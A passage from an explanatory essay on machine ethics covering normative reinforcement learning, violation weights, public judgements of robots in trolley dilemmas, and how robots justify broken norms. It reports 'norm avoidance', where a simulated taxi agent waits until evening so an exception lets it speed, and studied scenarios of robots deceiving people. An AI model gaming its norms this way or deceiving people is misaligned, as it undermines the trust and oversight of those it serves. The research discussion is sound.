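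One alternative is a supervisor that blocks forbidden actions. The supervisor in the 2022 paper translates the agent's surroundings and norms into defeasible logic, then uses a theorem prover to determine which actions comply. Alcaraz sees two weaknesses in supervisors that only block actions. First, an action that complies now may lead to a situation where every option breaks a norm. Second, when no action complies, the agent has to choose a violation without having learned which would be worse later.

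His own system takes its structure from the story of Pinocchio. The learning agent is the puppet, who chases rewards, and a "judge" plays the part of his conscience, Jiminy Cricket. The judge contains a model of each interested party, such as a taxi company and the police. Training proceeds as follows:

1. The agent acts, and the judge extracts simple facts from the result, such as "stopped", "on the road" and "parking space nearby".
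2. For each norm, the models put forward arguments about whether an exception applies. The taxi company's model might argue that taxis may stop on the road to pick up passengers, and the police model might reply that there was a parking space nearby.
3. If no exception survives and the agent has not complied, the judge reports a violation.
4. The agent keeps two running estimates for every action, one of the future reward and one of the future violations. It chooses the actions with the fewest expected violations, and among those the one with the highest expected reward.

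The norms are therefore separate from the reward, and no reward is large enough to outweigh a violation. A second version adds a tolerance margin. Suppose one action has a reward of 10 and no expected violations, and another has a reward of 15 and 0.2 expected violations. The strict version chooses the first, while a version with a margin of 0.3 chooses the second.

Alcaraz tested both versions on a simulated taxi in a small grid of streets. The norms forbade driving on the pavement, speeding, and stopping on the road. After two million training steps, the strict version completed the basic task without a violation and scored 77 points out of 79. It also obeyed the speed limit when a simulated human operator reimposed it despite an exception. On another map, the version with a margin took a shortcut across the pavement, which the margin allowed.

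The failure occurred in a variant where waiting carried no penalty until the taxi had a passenger. A taxi carrying a passenger in the evening counted as late, and late taxis were allowed to speed. The agent learned to wait until evening to pick up its passenger so it could speed. It broke no norm and earned the highest possible score.

Alcaraz calls this "norm avoidance" and compares it to people adopting dogs during the COVID-19 lockdowns so that they could go outside. His remedy is to hold the agent responsible when it makes an exception more likely than it had to. For example, a tram that may speed only when it is late should not wait longer at a stop to collect more passengers and then speed to the next one. An agent that only maximised reward behaved correctly in one of his six test cases, while agents using three versions of the remedy did so in four, five and all six.

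These cases were tiny and involved no chance, and Alcaraz decided which behaviour was correct. The most successful version also needs designers to label the agent's goals, so that it can distinguish a tram that waits to serve a crowded stop from one that waits so that it can speed. Norm avoidance is probably not limited to his system, because any planner that minimises violation costs can lower them by seeking out situations where a norm with a high violation cost doesn't apply.

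The taxi tests also contain no real norm conflict, because the taxi could always finish its job without a violation. They show that an agent can learn to give up reward for norms, but not that it can choose well between norms. The system as tested would choose badly because it counts every violation as 1, so speeding would count the same as driving along a pavement full of pedestrians. Alcaraz notes that a designer could give each norm its own weight instead, but that brings back the problem of finding the weights.

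### Where the weights come from

Kasenberg and Scheutz simply chose their weights, but many decisions stay the same across a wide range of values. The robot would still have vacuumed up the broken glass if the weight on injury had been 1,600 instead of 40,000. Designers can find the weights at which each decision changes, as with the wet floor, and consult people only about weights near those points.

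A program can also estimate weights from behaviour. *Learning and Obeying Conflicting Norms in Stochastic Domains* outlines a method that takes a list of norms and a record of what people did, then searches for the weights under which the best plan most resembles that record. If librarians usually shout when someone is about to slip, the method will weight falls more heavily than noise.

Because the program bases its estimates on people's conduct, it would underrate handwashing wherever busy nurses skip it. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), which simulates communities of agents, interprets such costs more modestly. Each agent in its model has its own violation costs, which represent how motivated it is to follow the norms it believes in. A nurse's motivation helps predict what she will do, but a hospital would not want its robot to copy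 that motivation.

A program can also learn little from behaviour about the weight of a norm that people never break to satisfy another. If nobody in the record ever injured someone to keep a room quiet, the program can infer that the norm against injury has a high weight, but not whether it is a hundred or a million times the weight of the norm for quiet.

Malle and colleagues propose a third source of violation costs, the strength of each norm's demand. They want a robot to minimise these costs, and they cite Kasenberg and Scheutz's algorithm as an example of how to do it. But Malle's scale of norm words may capture only the order of norms, which is not enough information to add up costs. If its ratings were used as costs, three frowned-upon acts would be worse than one forbidden act. The weights in the vacuum-cleaner test range from 1 to 40,000, and a scale from 1 to 11 can't express that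 range directly.

Researchers could convert demand into costs by asking people about choices instead of words. They could describe the wet floor, vary the chance that walking over will work, and find the point where people switch to shouting. Someone who switches when shouting is 20 percentage points more likely to work treats a fall as five times as bad as a shout. A few dozen such questions could put many norms on one scale, if people answered consistently.

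Even perfect weights cannot produce every compromise. Suppose a ward robot can follow one of three nightly routines:

- It delivers 20 items and never breaks the norm of quiet.
- It delivers 24 items and breaks the norm 5 times.
- It delivers 30 items and breaks it 10 times.

The third routine scores highest if the penalty for a breach is smaller than the value of a delivery, and the first scores highest if the penalty is larger. No weight makes the second score highest. As *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) explains, trying different weights can find only solutions on the outer edge of what is achievable on average. Here, alternating between the first and third routines averages 25 deliveries and 5 breaches a night, which beats the second. But patients would have a terrible night every other night, so a ward sister might well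 prefer the second routine.

### Whether small breaches add up

Weighing treats violations as amounts that can be added together, which is sometimes right. A reader loses only a moment if the robot disturbs them once, but a day's work if it does so every five minutes. A strict ranking would ignore this difference whenever a higher norm was at stake.

Adding up violations is less convincing when they affect different people. In the wet-floor example, five shouts count as much as one fall. But if each shout briefly annoys a different reader, nobody suffers anything like a broken hip, and it seems wrong to let someone fall to spare five people that annoyance.

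Very different patterns of violations can also have the same total. Two ward robots might each break the norm of quiet ten times in ten nights, one of them once every night and the other ten times in a single night. A weighted sum treats them as equal. Staff who think the second robot is worse could square each night's count before adding, which gives the first robot 10 and the second 100. The 2026 paper on ethical agents shows why testers must then look at individual runs. They cannot tell from average reward and average violations whether an agent learned to behave well on each occasion or only on average.

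Another problem with adding up violations over time is that the total depends on how long a time step lasts. Without discounting, a floor that stays dirty for an hour, with a weight of 1 per time step, adds 60 to the total if the robot counts in minutes and 3,600 if it counts in seconds. The weight of a lasting violation is therefore meaningful only once the unit of time is fixed.

Discounting keeps these sums from growing without limit. With a factor of 0.99, a norm of weight *w* can never add more than 100*w* to the total, however long the robot breaks it. A dirty floor can therefore never outweigh an immediate injury. But discounting also makes grave future violations count for less. An injury 1,000 steps from now counts as 40,000 × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1.7, less than a dirty floor over the next two steps. If the robot could prevent that injury only by acting now, it would clean the floor instead.

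Kasenberg and Scheutz admit that discounting future wrongs is debatable, and they consider two alternatives. Planning only up to a fixed time has a similar fault, because it ignores everything later. Minimising the average cost per step over an endless future is worse, because a single injury has no effect on the average. Alcaraz recommends leaving future violations undiscounted in tasks that are sure to end. This is probably the best approach for a robot that works in shifts, as long as it still counts violations it causes in the next shift.

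### Whether everything has a price

The weights for the vacuum cleaner imply that one injury is as bad as damaging the robot 200 times. The robot would therefore accept up to a 1 in 200 risk of injuring someone to save itself from damage. Many people would object to that figure, and some would object to setting any figure.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock calls it a taboo trade-off when someone weighs a value that people hold sacred, such as a life, against an ordinary one, such as money. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), he and his colleagues asked people to judge a hospital administrator who could spend a million dollars on a child's liver transplant or on the hospital's other needs. People condemned him if he chose the hospital's other needs. Even when he saved the child, they thought less of him if he had taken a long time to decide. But when he had to choose between two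 sick children, which Tetlock calls a tragic trade-off, long deliberation made him look better.

A robot that uses a single scale to weigh injuries to people and scratches on objects constantly makes taboo trade-offs. Even if it does the right thing every time, people may be outraged when they learn how it decided.

People who refuse to put a price on life still accept some risk to it for ordinary benefits, which suggests that sacred and ordinary values can be compared on a common scale. Hospitals have budgets, and a library could rule out falls entirely only by closing. Tetlock's experiments show that people dislike seeing the comparison made, not that they never make it. This dislike may be useful, because someone who won't discuss the price of a life is hard to talk into a bad trade, whereas a robot that weighs everything can reach a terrible decision because of one wrong estimate.

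Some researchers keep the scores separate instead of combining them on a single scale. In *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025), each objective has its own score, and one way of behaving beats another only if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. This keeps the trade-off visible but often doesn't settle it. Shouting is better at preventing the fall but walking over is quieter, so neither beats the other.

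A more practical reply combines weights with hard limits. The designer could forbid any plan with more than a 15% risk of a fall and let the robot weigh the rest. The table compares this with weighing alone and with a strict ranking. In the last column, students are sitting an exam, so breaking the quiet has a weight of 5 instead of 2.

| Method | Walking works with chance 0.5 | Walking works with chance 0.89 | Walking works with chance 0.5, during an exam |
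|---|---|---|---|
| Weights alone | Shout | Walk | Walk |
| Strict ranking, harm first | Shout | Shout | Shout |
| 15% limit, then weights | Shout | Walk | Shout |

To avoid disturbing the exam, a robot that only weighs costs leaves the reader with an even chance of falling. A robot that follows the strict ranking disturbs the exam over a one-point difference in risk. The robot with a limit avoids both mistakes. A tolerance margin like Alcaraz's would work equally well here, because walking over is almost as safe as shouting in the second column and far more dangerous in the other two.

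Kasenberg and Scheutz sketch a different mixture, in which norms fall into ranked classes and weights apply only within a class. They didn't use it in their tests. Putting harm in a higher class than quiet would stop five shouts from outweighing a fall, but the robot would again shout to lower the chance of a fall by one percentage point.

Limits have their own problems. Sometimes no plan meets the limit, and the robot needs a fallback, such as taking the plan with the lowest risk. Like the risk threshold for the delivery robot, a limit treats two nearly equal risks very differently when they fall on opposite sides of it. A limit on each action also does not limit the total risk. A robot that accepts one extra percentage point of risk a hundred times will, on average, let one more person fall.

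The designer could instead limit the total risk over a year. The robot would then have to decide how much of that risk to take on each occasion, and it could do so sensibly only by weighing the benefit of taking a little more risk each time.

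## Whether people hold robots to the same norms as humans

Most people have judged other people all their lives but have hardly ever judged a robot. If a designer asks them how much extra risk of a fall they would accept to keep a reading room quiet, they may well picture a librarian making the choice. The designer would then have weights and limits that suit a librarian but could be wrong for a robot, if people expect something different of robots.

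Psychologists have studied these expectations mainly with imagined emergencies in which a human or a robot can sacrifice one person to save several. Their results look contradictory, partly because different researchers have asked different questions.

### Norms, wrongness and blame

Researchers can find out which norm people apply to an agent by asking what it should do. Asking whether it acted wrongly measures how people judge the act, while asking how much blame it deserves measures how they judge the agent. Malle and Scheutz pointed out in 2015 that blame also depends on what the agent caused, intended and could have done instead.

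Suppose a nurse and a robot each leave a fallen patient alone. People might agree that both should have stayed, but blame the nurse less because she was at the end of a double shift. A difference in blame therefore doesn't show that people apply different norms to humans and robots.

People can give different answers even to two questions about the norm itself. In *The Alignment Target Problem*, Chen and Xie (2026) asked 1,002 American adults whether it was permissible for an agent to divert a runaway train towards one miner to save four, and whether the agent should do it. Of the 715 who said the agent should, 89 also called it impermissible. Those two answers violate the consistency axiom of standard deontic logic, but someone who believes in genuine moral dilemmas could sensibly give both.

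### A runaway train in a mine

Chen and Xie borrowed their story from Malle and colleagues, who in 2015 published the first comparison of people's moral judgements of humans and robots. Four miners are stuck in a train without brakes or steering, which is about to crash into a wall and kill them. Someone at the controls can switch it onto a side rail, where it will slow down but kill a single miner working there. In some versions a repairman has to decide, and in others an "advanced state-of-the-art repair robot" does.

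In two online experiments with 316 people in total, participants expected the robot more strongly than the human to sacrifice the one miner. According to *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, they also found the sacrifice more permissible for the robot, and far fewer of them called it wrong when the robot made it. They blamed the human much more for acting than for doing nothing, but blamed the robot almost as much for doing nothing as for acting. Malle and colleagues concluded that people apply different norms to humans and robots, and expect robots to make the utilitarian choice, which saves the most lives.

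A sample of 316 people is small for this conclusion. Dividing them evenly across two experiments, two agents and two decisions would leave about 40 people for each combination.

### Whether appearance matters

In the 2015 study, participants had to imagine the robot for themselves. *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, by Malle, Scheutz, and their colleagues, added drawings in 2016. The agent was a human, a mechanical-looking robot, a humanoid robot, or an AI system that watched the mine through cameras. The text about the two robots was identical. Each participant saw one agent make one decision, then set a slider between no blame and the most blame possible.

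The team ran three experiments, with 633, 941 and 423 people. The table shows the average blame for the human and the robot in the first and third experiments. In the third, the agent could open a chute to drop a heavy cart in front of the train. Some participants in that experiment saw no picture.

| | Blame for acting | Blame for doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: human | 47.9 | 27.8 |
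| Experiment 1: mechanical robot | 24.0 | 31.4 |
| Experiment 3, text only: human | 53.0 | 22.3 |
| Experiment 3, text only: robot | 26.4 | 26.4 |
| Experiment 3, with picture: human | 49.9 | 32.2 |
| Experiment 3, with picture: mechanical robot | 33.6 | 38.7 |

In the first experiment, people blamed the human much more for acting than for doing nothing, but not the robot. This difference disappeared when the wording in the story was "direct the train toward the single miner" instead of "switch the train onto the side rail". It also did not appear in the second and largest experiment, where people blamed both agents more for acting, by 18.1 points for the human and 13.4 for the robot.

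The statistical support in the third experiment is also weaker than it looks. Malle and Scheutz report a p-value of .031 for the text-only comparison, but their test statistic corresponds to a p-value of about .06 on the usual two-sided test. The comparison with pictures had a p-value of .08.

Judgements of wrongness showed no reliable difference. In the third experiment, 18% of people called it wrong when the mechanical robot acted and 24% when it did nothing, compared with 25% and 20% for the human. Malle and Scheutz mention that other recent studies in their laboratory had usually found little or none of the difference in wrongness that they reported in 2015.

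People blamed the humanoid robot in roughly the same pattern as the human. In the first experiment, they blamed it 10.3 points more for acting than for doing nothing, but blamed the mechanical robot 7.4 points less for acting. Malle and Scheutz tentatively conclude that a human-like appearance leads people to treat a robot more like a person, but the difference between the two robots was not statistically significant (p = .11). People also judged the AI system much as they judged the human, although it had no body. Malle and Scheutz suspect that people had no clear picture of an AI and relied on their general sense of right and wrong instead, but the researchers had no independent evidence for this.

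Laakasuo (2021) also varied a robot's appearance, in two experiments, with a different result. According to Neuroscience News' *The Appearance of Robots Affects Our Perception*, people considered a decision less ethical when a humanoid robot made it than when a human or an ordinary-looking robot made the same one. Both results can be true, because people might disapprove of whatever a humanoid robot decides and still blame it more for acting than for doing nothing. But a manufacturer would draw opposite conclusions from them about whether a human face will make people treat its robot like a person.

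### Drones, and participants in Japan

In 2019, Malle and colleagues replaced the mine with a military decision. A human drone pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI agent could either launch a strike that risked a child's life to prevent a terrorist attack, or cancel the strike and risk the attack. According to *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming*, people blamed the pilot far more for cancelling than for launching, but blamed the two machines about equally for either decision.

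In the mine case, people blamed the human more for killing someone, but here they blamed the pilot more for refusing to. This may be because a pilot belongs to a chain of command that expects strikes to go ahead, so he needs a justification for cancelling one. People may not think of a drone as having superiors it could let down.

Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, compared participants in Japan and the United States, who differed somewhat in how far they treated robots as moral agents and in which norms they imposed on them. But in both countries, people put more blame on robots that failed to intervene. *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* reports that Komatsu and colleagues found that neither the type of agent nor its decision affected whether people called the act wrong, so the difference was again in blame.

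### The thirteen studies of 2025

Malle and colleagues returned to the question in thirteen studies, reported in *People's judgments of humans and robots in a classic moral dilemma* (2025). According to Chen and Xie's summary, people hold humans and robots to similar norms in such dilemmas, and the one distinctive difference is that people blame humans less than robots for doing nothing. Malle and colleagues thus abandon the main conclusion of 2015, that the norms differ, and keep only part of the finding about blame.

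In Chen and Xie's own experiment, people applied similar norms to a human repairman and a robot. For each agent, 71.1% of people thought it was permitted to divert the train. When asked whether the agent *should* divert it, 73.1% said yes for the repairman and 78.7% for the robot, which was not a significant difference. But only about 250 people judged each agent, and the 95% confidence interval for that gap runs from about 2 points higher for the repairman to 13 points higher for the robot. People may still expect slightly more utilitarian choices from robots.

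The averages from 2016 appear to contradict the 2025 finding on blame. In the table, the human got only 3 to 7 points less blame than the robot for doing nothing, but 16 to 27 points more for acting. Much of this pattern could come from people who refuse to blame a machine at all. In the first experiment, 35.5% of participants rejected artificial agents as targets of blame, often showing this by setting the slider to zero, which lowered the robot's averages.

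If a third of the people judging the mechanical robot had done this, the other two thirds would have given it an average blame rating of 36 for acting and 47 for doing nothing, compared with 48 and 28 for the human. The gap between robot and human would then be larger for doing nothing, as in 2025. Removing the zeros could therefore change a researcher's conclusion from people blaming robots less than humans to nearly the opposite.

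### Sympathy for an impossible choice

Malle and colleagues propose sympathy as the explanation. People can imagine standing at the switch and being unable to bring themselves to kill someone, so they partly excuse a repairman who does nothing. They don't imagine a robot in that state, so they don't excuse its inaction.

This fits the finding that people apply similar norms to humans and robots but blame them differently, since an excuse reduces blame without changing what someone should have done. It also fits the 2016 finding that participants credited robots with very little capacity for fear, pain or pleasure, but a moderate capacity for self-control, thought and memory. Someone who believes that a robot cannot be afraid has little reason to excuse it for freezing.

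Other results fit the sympathy explanation less well. A repairman who diverts the train faces the same impossible choice as one who does not, yet he gets the most blame of anyone in the table. The drone pilot who could not bring himself to endanger a child should have attracted sympathy, but people blamed him heavily. People also blamed the AI system, a set of cameras, in the same pattern as the human, although few of them can have sympathised with it. Changing a phrase removed the asymmetry, even though the choice was just as hard.

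Some people may care more about the difference between killing and letting die when the agent is human. Chen and Xie asked participants to explain their answers, and an AI model sorted the explanations by theme. This difference was the main theme for 14.2% of those who judged the repairman but only 7.2% of those who judged the robot. Chen and Xie treat these figures as tentative. If the pattern is real, it would explain why people blame a human so much for acting, but the sympathy account would still be needed to explain any extra leniency towards a human who does nothing.

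Another possibility is that people judge machines mainly by outcomes and humans more by intentions. Researchers concluded this from a set of more than 80 experiments, cited in *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022). People judged machines more like humans when they thought the machines could plan and act, but not when they thought the machines could feel. This is evidence against an explanation based on sympathy for feelings, but it isn't conclusive, because sympathy for someone with a hard decision might depend only on seeing that they have a decision to make.

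### Why other studies disagree

Other researchers have found equal, harsher and milder judgements of machines. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) found that people blamed an agent for violating a norm whether it was a human or a machine. When both were involved, blaming one more meant blaming the other less. In *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, Yuyan Zhang and colleagues reported that people considered an AI agent's behaviour in a trolley dilemma more immoral and more blameworthy than a human's, whichever decision it made. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* mentions a study by Shank and DeSanti in which people judged AI systems significantly less harshly than humans, based on real cases of AI systems breaking moral norms.

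Some of this disagreement comes from differences in the scenarios. Meier and colleagues compared agents that broke a norm with agents that kept one, so participants had a clear standard for assigning blame. In a trolley dilemma, every option breaks a norm, so participants' judgments can depend more on their ideas about what humans and machines are like.

Dilemmas also differ in how the victim dies. In the mine, the single miner's death is a side effect of saving the others. In the footbridge version, the agent has to use the victim, typically by pushing a man off a bridge to stop the trolley. Chen and Xie report that people apply similar norms to humans and robots in cases like the mine. When the agent must use someone, however, more people think a robot should sacrifice the person than think a human should. Yuyan Zhang and colleagues found that in the footbridge dilemma, the action affected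 people's judgements but the type of agent did not. The two findings are compatible because Zhang and colleagues asked how immoral and blameworthy the behaviour was, not what the agent should do.

People also don't always want robots to maximise good results. Chen and Xie cite a study by Kneer and Viehoff about sharing out scarce resources, in which people were more likely to say that an AI should choose fairness over total benefit than to say the same of a human. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments with 3,752 people about an accident in which a rescuer can save either one innocent victim or the two people who caused it. People thought better of a robot that saved the innocent victim than of one that saved the two culprits. When all the victims were equally innocent or equally guilty, people thought better of the robot that saved two. In the mine scenario, nobody is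 to blame for the runaway train, so participants who compared the victims' guilt would give the same answers as participants who counted lives.

Reminding people that somebody programmed the robot also changes their answers. Chen and Xie gave two more groups the same mine story but added that the company's engineers had programmed the robot. One group judged the robot and the other judged the engineers.

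| Who participants judged | Permissible to divert | Should divert |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot, with its programmers mentioned | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Engineers who program the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

When people were asked what should happen, mentioning the programmers lowered support by 10.4 points if they were judging the robot and by 13.4 points if they were judging the engineers. Both results differed significantly from those for the plain robot, but not from those for the repairman. Chen and Xie suggest that support fell because programming a machine turns a tragic exception into a standing policy, or because people object to letting machines make such decisions at all. Earlier results may therefore have differed partly because only some of the stories brought a human designer to mind.

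### Nurses, lifeguards and advisers

A hospital robot will have to decide whether to do as a doctor or a patient says far more often than it will have to choose who dies. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* describes experiments about nurses in this position. People accepted a human nurse forcing a patient to take medication, but not a robot nurse doing so, even though the circumstances and results were identical. They accepted disobedience from both human and robot nurses if an order might violate the patient's autonomy.

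People let both human and robot nurses disobey an order to protect a patient, but they let only human nurses overrule the patient. This is a problem for a robot that learns by watching staff, because it would occasionally see nurses give medicine to a patient who had refused it and might conclude that it was allowed to do the same.

The rescue experiments show a similar difference. According to *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited*, people judged a human lifeguard no more harshly whichever victims he chose to save, but they judged a robot's decision as bad if it saved two drunk people who had caused the accident instead of one innocent person. In both cases, people gave the robot less discretion than a human in the same job. Two examples are too few to establish a general rule, but they suggest that designers should not assume a robot has the same permissions as a human in that job.

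Some people think a robot should not make such decisions at all. Bigman and Gray, in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, found this aversion in studies of driving, law, medicine and war, and they attribute it partly to the belief that machines lack a complete mind. Asking participants what a robot should do about the train presupposes that the robot may decide. Chen and Xie sorted their participants' explanations and found that 7.6% of those who judged the plain robot objected mainly that robots lack moral agency. This rose to 12.4% when the story mentioned the robot's programmers. The aversion cannot be completely general, though, because people accept a robot nurse's decision to disobey.

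A robot might also advise a person who then acts. Starr, Malle and Williams (2021) ask what a robot should recommend to a human coworker who faces a trolley dilemma. It could recommend doing nothing, because people would then blame the coworker less, or making the sacrifice, because people normally expect a robot to choose that. If norms for humans and robots are as similar as the 2025 studies indicate, both should prescribe the same action, but people may still blame the coworker more for following the advice. A good adviser would probably recommend what the coworker ought to do and warn them how others may react.

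### How much weight ordinary people's judgements deserve

Scheutz and Malle argue that ordinary people's judgements can inform the moral and legal requirements for robots that may have to take a life. There is a good democratic reason to consider these judgements, since people who share a hospital or a road with robots bear the consequences of the robots' choices. Moral principles mostly leave everyday manners open, so people's expectations may be the only guide there.

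The case for following public opinion is weaker in matters of life and death, because people's answers depend on details that seem morally irrelevant. In 2016, describing the same act in different words changed how people distributed blame, and a different drawing may have done so too. A designer who wanted to follow public opinion could therefore influence the answer by choosing how to word the question.

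Every robot has designers, so people who are told about the engineers are better informed. Chen and Xie therefore ask whether a designer should follow people's norms for humans, for AI systems, or for those who program AI systems. They warn that a robot built to satisfy norms for AI systems might seem inappropriate to people once they learn that someone deliberately programmed it that way. In their experiment, the choice of norms would not have changed the majority's verdict, since at least 65% favoured diverting the train in all four versions. But it would change any weights that a designer calculated from the percentages, and it could reverse the verdict where opinion was more evenly split.

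Even a stable majority might be mistaken, as societies that demanded blood revenge were. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) also asks who has the right to choose the principles that AI follows, and on what basis. MINT's *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025) summarises an argument by Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov that, when people reasonably disagree, collecting the public's judgements gives neither sufficient reason to believe that the result is right nor the political legitimacy to impose it. A third of Chen and Xie's participants thought that diverting the train was impermissible, and learning that they were outnumbered would give them no reason to change their minds.

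Somebody has to decide what the robot does, and an engineer who consults nobody has even less legitimacy than one who follows a survey. That is a good reason to conduct surveys, but it doesn't follow that the majority's answer should go straight into the robot. A hospital board or a regulator could use the results as evidence, hear objections, and take responsibility for the decision.

Designers should be especially careful about using blame to guide design. In the first 2016 experiment, people blamed the human more when he diverted the train, but they also found him more intelligent and trustworthy. A robot designed to minimize blame might therefore behave in ways that make people trust it less. And if a robot's appearance affects how much people blame it, a manufacturer could reduce complaints by changing the robot's face but not its conduct.

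People's reasons for objecting also matter. They may reject forced medication by a robot nurse because they doubt that a machine can tell when a patient is too confused to refuse. In that case, they could come to accept it from a robot that proved reliable at this. But if they believe that only a human may overrule a person's refusal, no improvement in the robot would satisfy them. Both groups would give the same answer if survey researchers asked only whether the act is acceptable.

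## How an agent should answer for the norm it broke

People who object to a robot's decision will usually want to hear its reasons. Suppose a patient tells a care robot, in confidence, that she has stopped taking her heart tablets and is hiding them in a drawer. The robot can keep her secret and let her risk a heart attack, or tell the nurse and betray her trust. Even if telling the nurse is the right choice, without an explanation the patient can't tell whether the robot weighed her secret against her safety or simply reports everything it hears, and she has to decide whether to confide in it again.

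### Explaining, justifying, apologising and repairing

The robot could answer her in several ways:

- An explanation tells her why it acted: "I told the nurse because you weren't taking your tablets."
- A justification also names the norm that the action upheld: "I told her because protecting your life matters more than keeping a secret."
- An apology admits that the action wronged her: "I'm sorry I broke your confidence."
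- A repair reduces the damage. The robot might ask the nurse not to tell the family, or fetch a doctor so that the patient can say why she stopped.

Sarathy, Wilson and colleagues (2016), in *Enabling Basic Normative HRI in a Cognitive Robotic Architecture*, write that people reprimanded for breaking a norm must normally either apologise or explain why breaking it was justified. A kitchen assistant who hands the chef a knife blade first, for example, can expect such a reprimand.

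When norms conflict and a robot breaks a patient's confidence by telling a nurse, it may owe the patient something even if it chose correctly, as Ross thought about broken promises. But an apology alone would mislead her, because people who apologise usually mean that they will act differently next time. The robot should also tell her that it would inform the nurse again.

Research on how robots can repair trust has mostly been about mistakes. In *Would You Trust Me Now?*, Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf compared apology, denial and compensation in a laboratory after failures of competence or integrity. Integrity failures damaged people's moral trust in the robot more, while competence failures affected their trust in its performance. Denial made people more uncomfortable than apology or compensation after both kinds of failure. *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes*, which also tests explanation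 and silence, notes that earlier research on repairing trust had mixed results.

A robot that breaks one norm to keep a more important one has not made a mistake, so it can offer a justification as well as an apology. Compensating for the breach is harder because the robot can't make the nurse forget what she heard.

### Whether justifications preserve trust

*The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* reports three experiments with 3,596 people in total. After a robot violated a norm, justifications reduced moral disapproval and restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness more than mere explanations did, even among people who morally disagreed with the robot's action.

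The paper concludes that people blame the robot for the particular violation but also credit it with being able to make trustworthy decisions in general. The patient might therefore stay angry about her tablets and still conclude that the robot takes secrets seriously. She could not learn this from the explanation, because a robot that reported everything could truthfully give the same one.

The finding held in all three experiments, which averaged about 1,200 participants each, far more than most of the studies of blame. It should both encourage and worry designers. If a justification restores trust even among people who think the decision was wrong, a robot that makes bad decisions may keep their trust by justifying them well. A hospital should therefore review the robot's decisions separately from patients' reactions to its reasons.

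Experiments of this kind need believable norm conflicts, which are hard to write because participants have to notice the violation and understand why an agent might commit it. *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* (Rosero, Dula and colleagues, 2024) sets its stories in a patient's home, a holiday rental and a shop, because robots are increasingly common in such places. The team, which included Malle and Elizabeth Phillips, a psychologist at George Mason University, tested the stories on 405 people and revised them for clarity.

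Participants in the main study also reported which behaviour they had been judging. Depending on the story, 60% to 72% explicitly named the intended one. The others described it indirectly or had something else in mind, so even with a carefully tested story, readers may not all see the same conflict.

### When the broken norm is honesty

Rosero and colleagues studied three kinds of deception that the philosopher John Danaher had distinguished. Each of the 498 participants read one story:

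- *External state deception* misrepresents the world outside the robot. A robot carer tells Maria, who has late-stage Alzheimer's disease, that her husband will be home soon, although he died about three years ago.
- *Hidden state deception* conceals something the robot can do. A cleaning robot in a holiday rental secretly films a guest.
- *Superficial state deception* suggests a capacity that the robot lacks. A robot that feels nothing helps to carry a couch and says it will be sore tomorrow. A worried colleague tells it to stop and gets another worker to take over.

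| | Lie to Maria | Secret filming | False soreness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average approval (−100 to 100) | 22.7 | −74.6 | −39.3 |
| Average deceptiveness (0 to 100) | 62.4 | 78.3 | 60.4 |
| Called the behaviour deceptive | 55% | 73% | 55% |
| Gave a common justification for it | 58% | 24% | 27% |
| Said it was not justifiable | 6% | 36% | 23% |

People found the lie and the false soreness about equally deceptive, but on average they approved only of the lie. Of the 98 who gave a common justification for it, 64 said it prevented harm and 34 said it spared Maria's feelings. They apparently saw a conflict between norms in which honesty was less important. Opinions still varied widely, with a standard deviation of 59 points.

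Many people held the property's owner or manager responsible for the filming. Of the 161 who read that story, 111 said this person had also been deceptive. A justification from the robot would probably not satisfy them, since they would want one from the owner.

The stories also differ in how much reason they give for the deception. Maria's story explains why the truth would hurt her and why the robot cannot avoid answering. The filming story mentions recent robberies nearby but gives no reason for the filming, and 23 people justified it by citing robberies or safety. The gap in approval may therefore reflect how good a reason each story supplied. Rosero and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one story for each kind of deception, and they recommend templates that researchers could adapt to all three kinds. For example, the robot in Maria's home might secretly film her in case she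 falls.

The participants also came up with the justifications themselves, so the study does not show that people would accept them from a robot. Maria's robot could not justify its lie to her without revealing the truth. It could justify the lie to her family or doctor, and a designer could require it to report every such lie to them.

### Producing a justification from norms and a plan

A robot that plans with explicit norms already has most of the information it needs to justify its actions. Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions*, built a program that turns this information into English. In their example, a robot goes shopping for someone who wants a pair of glasses and a watch. It can afford only one, but it could also leave without paying.

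The robot has a rule to leave with everything the person wants and a stronger rule against stealing. The second one is written as follows, where *o* stands for any object in the shop:

**G** ¬(*leave* ∧ *holding*(*o*) ∧ ¬*bought*(*o*))

The robot must never leave while holding something it has not bought, and each stolen object counts as a separate violation. The planner combines ranked classes of rules with weights, as Kasenberg and Scheutz sketched a year earlier. The robot buys the glasses and leaves the watch behind.

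When someone asks why it did something, the program works through these steps:

1. It checks whether the question is based on a mistake. If the user asks why it didn't buy anything, it replies that it bought the glasses.
2. It checks whether it could have done otherwise. If the user asks why it didn't buy everything, it replies that this was impossible.
3. If it could have done otherwise, it constructs an alternative plan and compares the violations. If the user asks why it didn't leave the shop with everything, it replies that it could have, but that this would have broken more important rules. The user can then ask which rule, and how the robot would have broken it.

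The program also admits when a choice was arbitrary. If the user asks why it bought the glasses, it says it could have avoided buying them without breaking a more important rule. A robot that had to choose between two equally urgent patients could truthfully give the same kind of answer, though it would need to use kinder words.

The care robot could use this method to tell the patient which more important rule it would have broken by keeping her secret. That justification relies entirely on the ranking of the rules. If she replies that it is her life and her decision, the robot can't defend the ranking itself, because its designers entered the priorities by hand.

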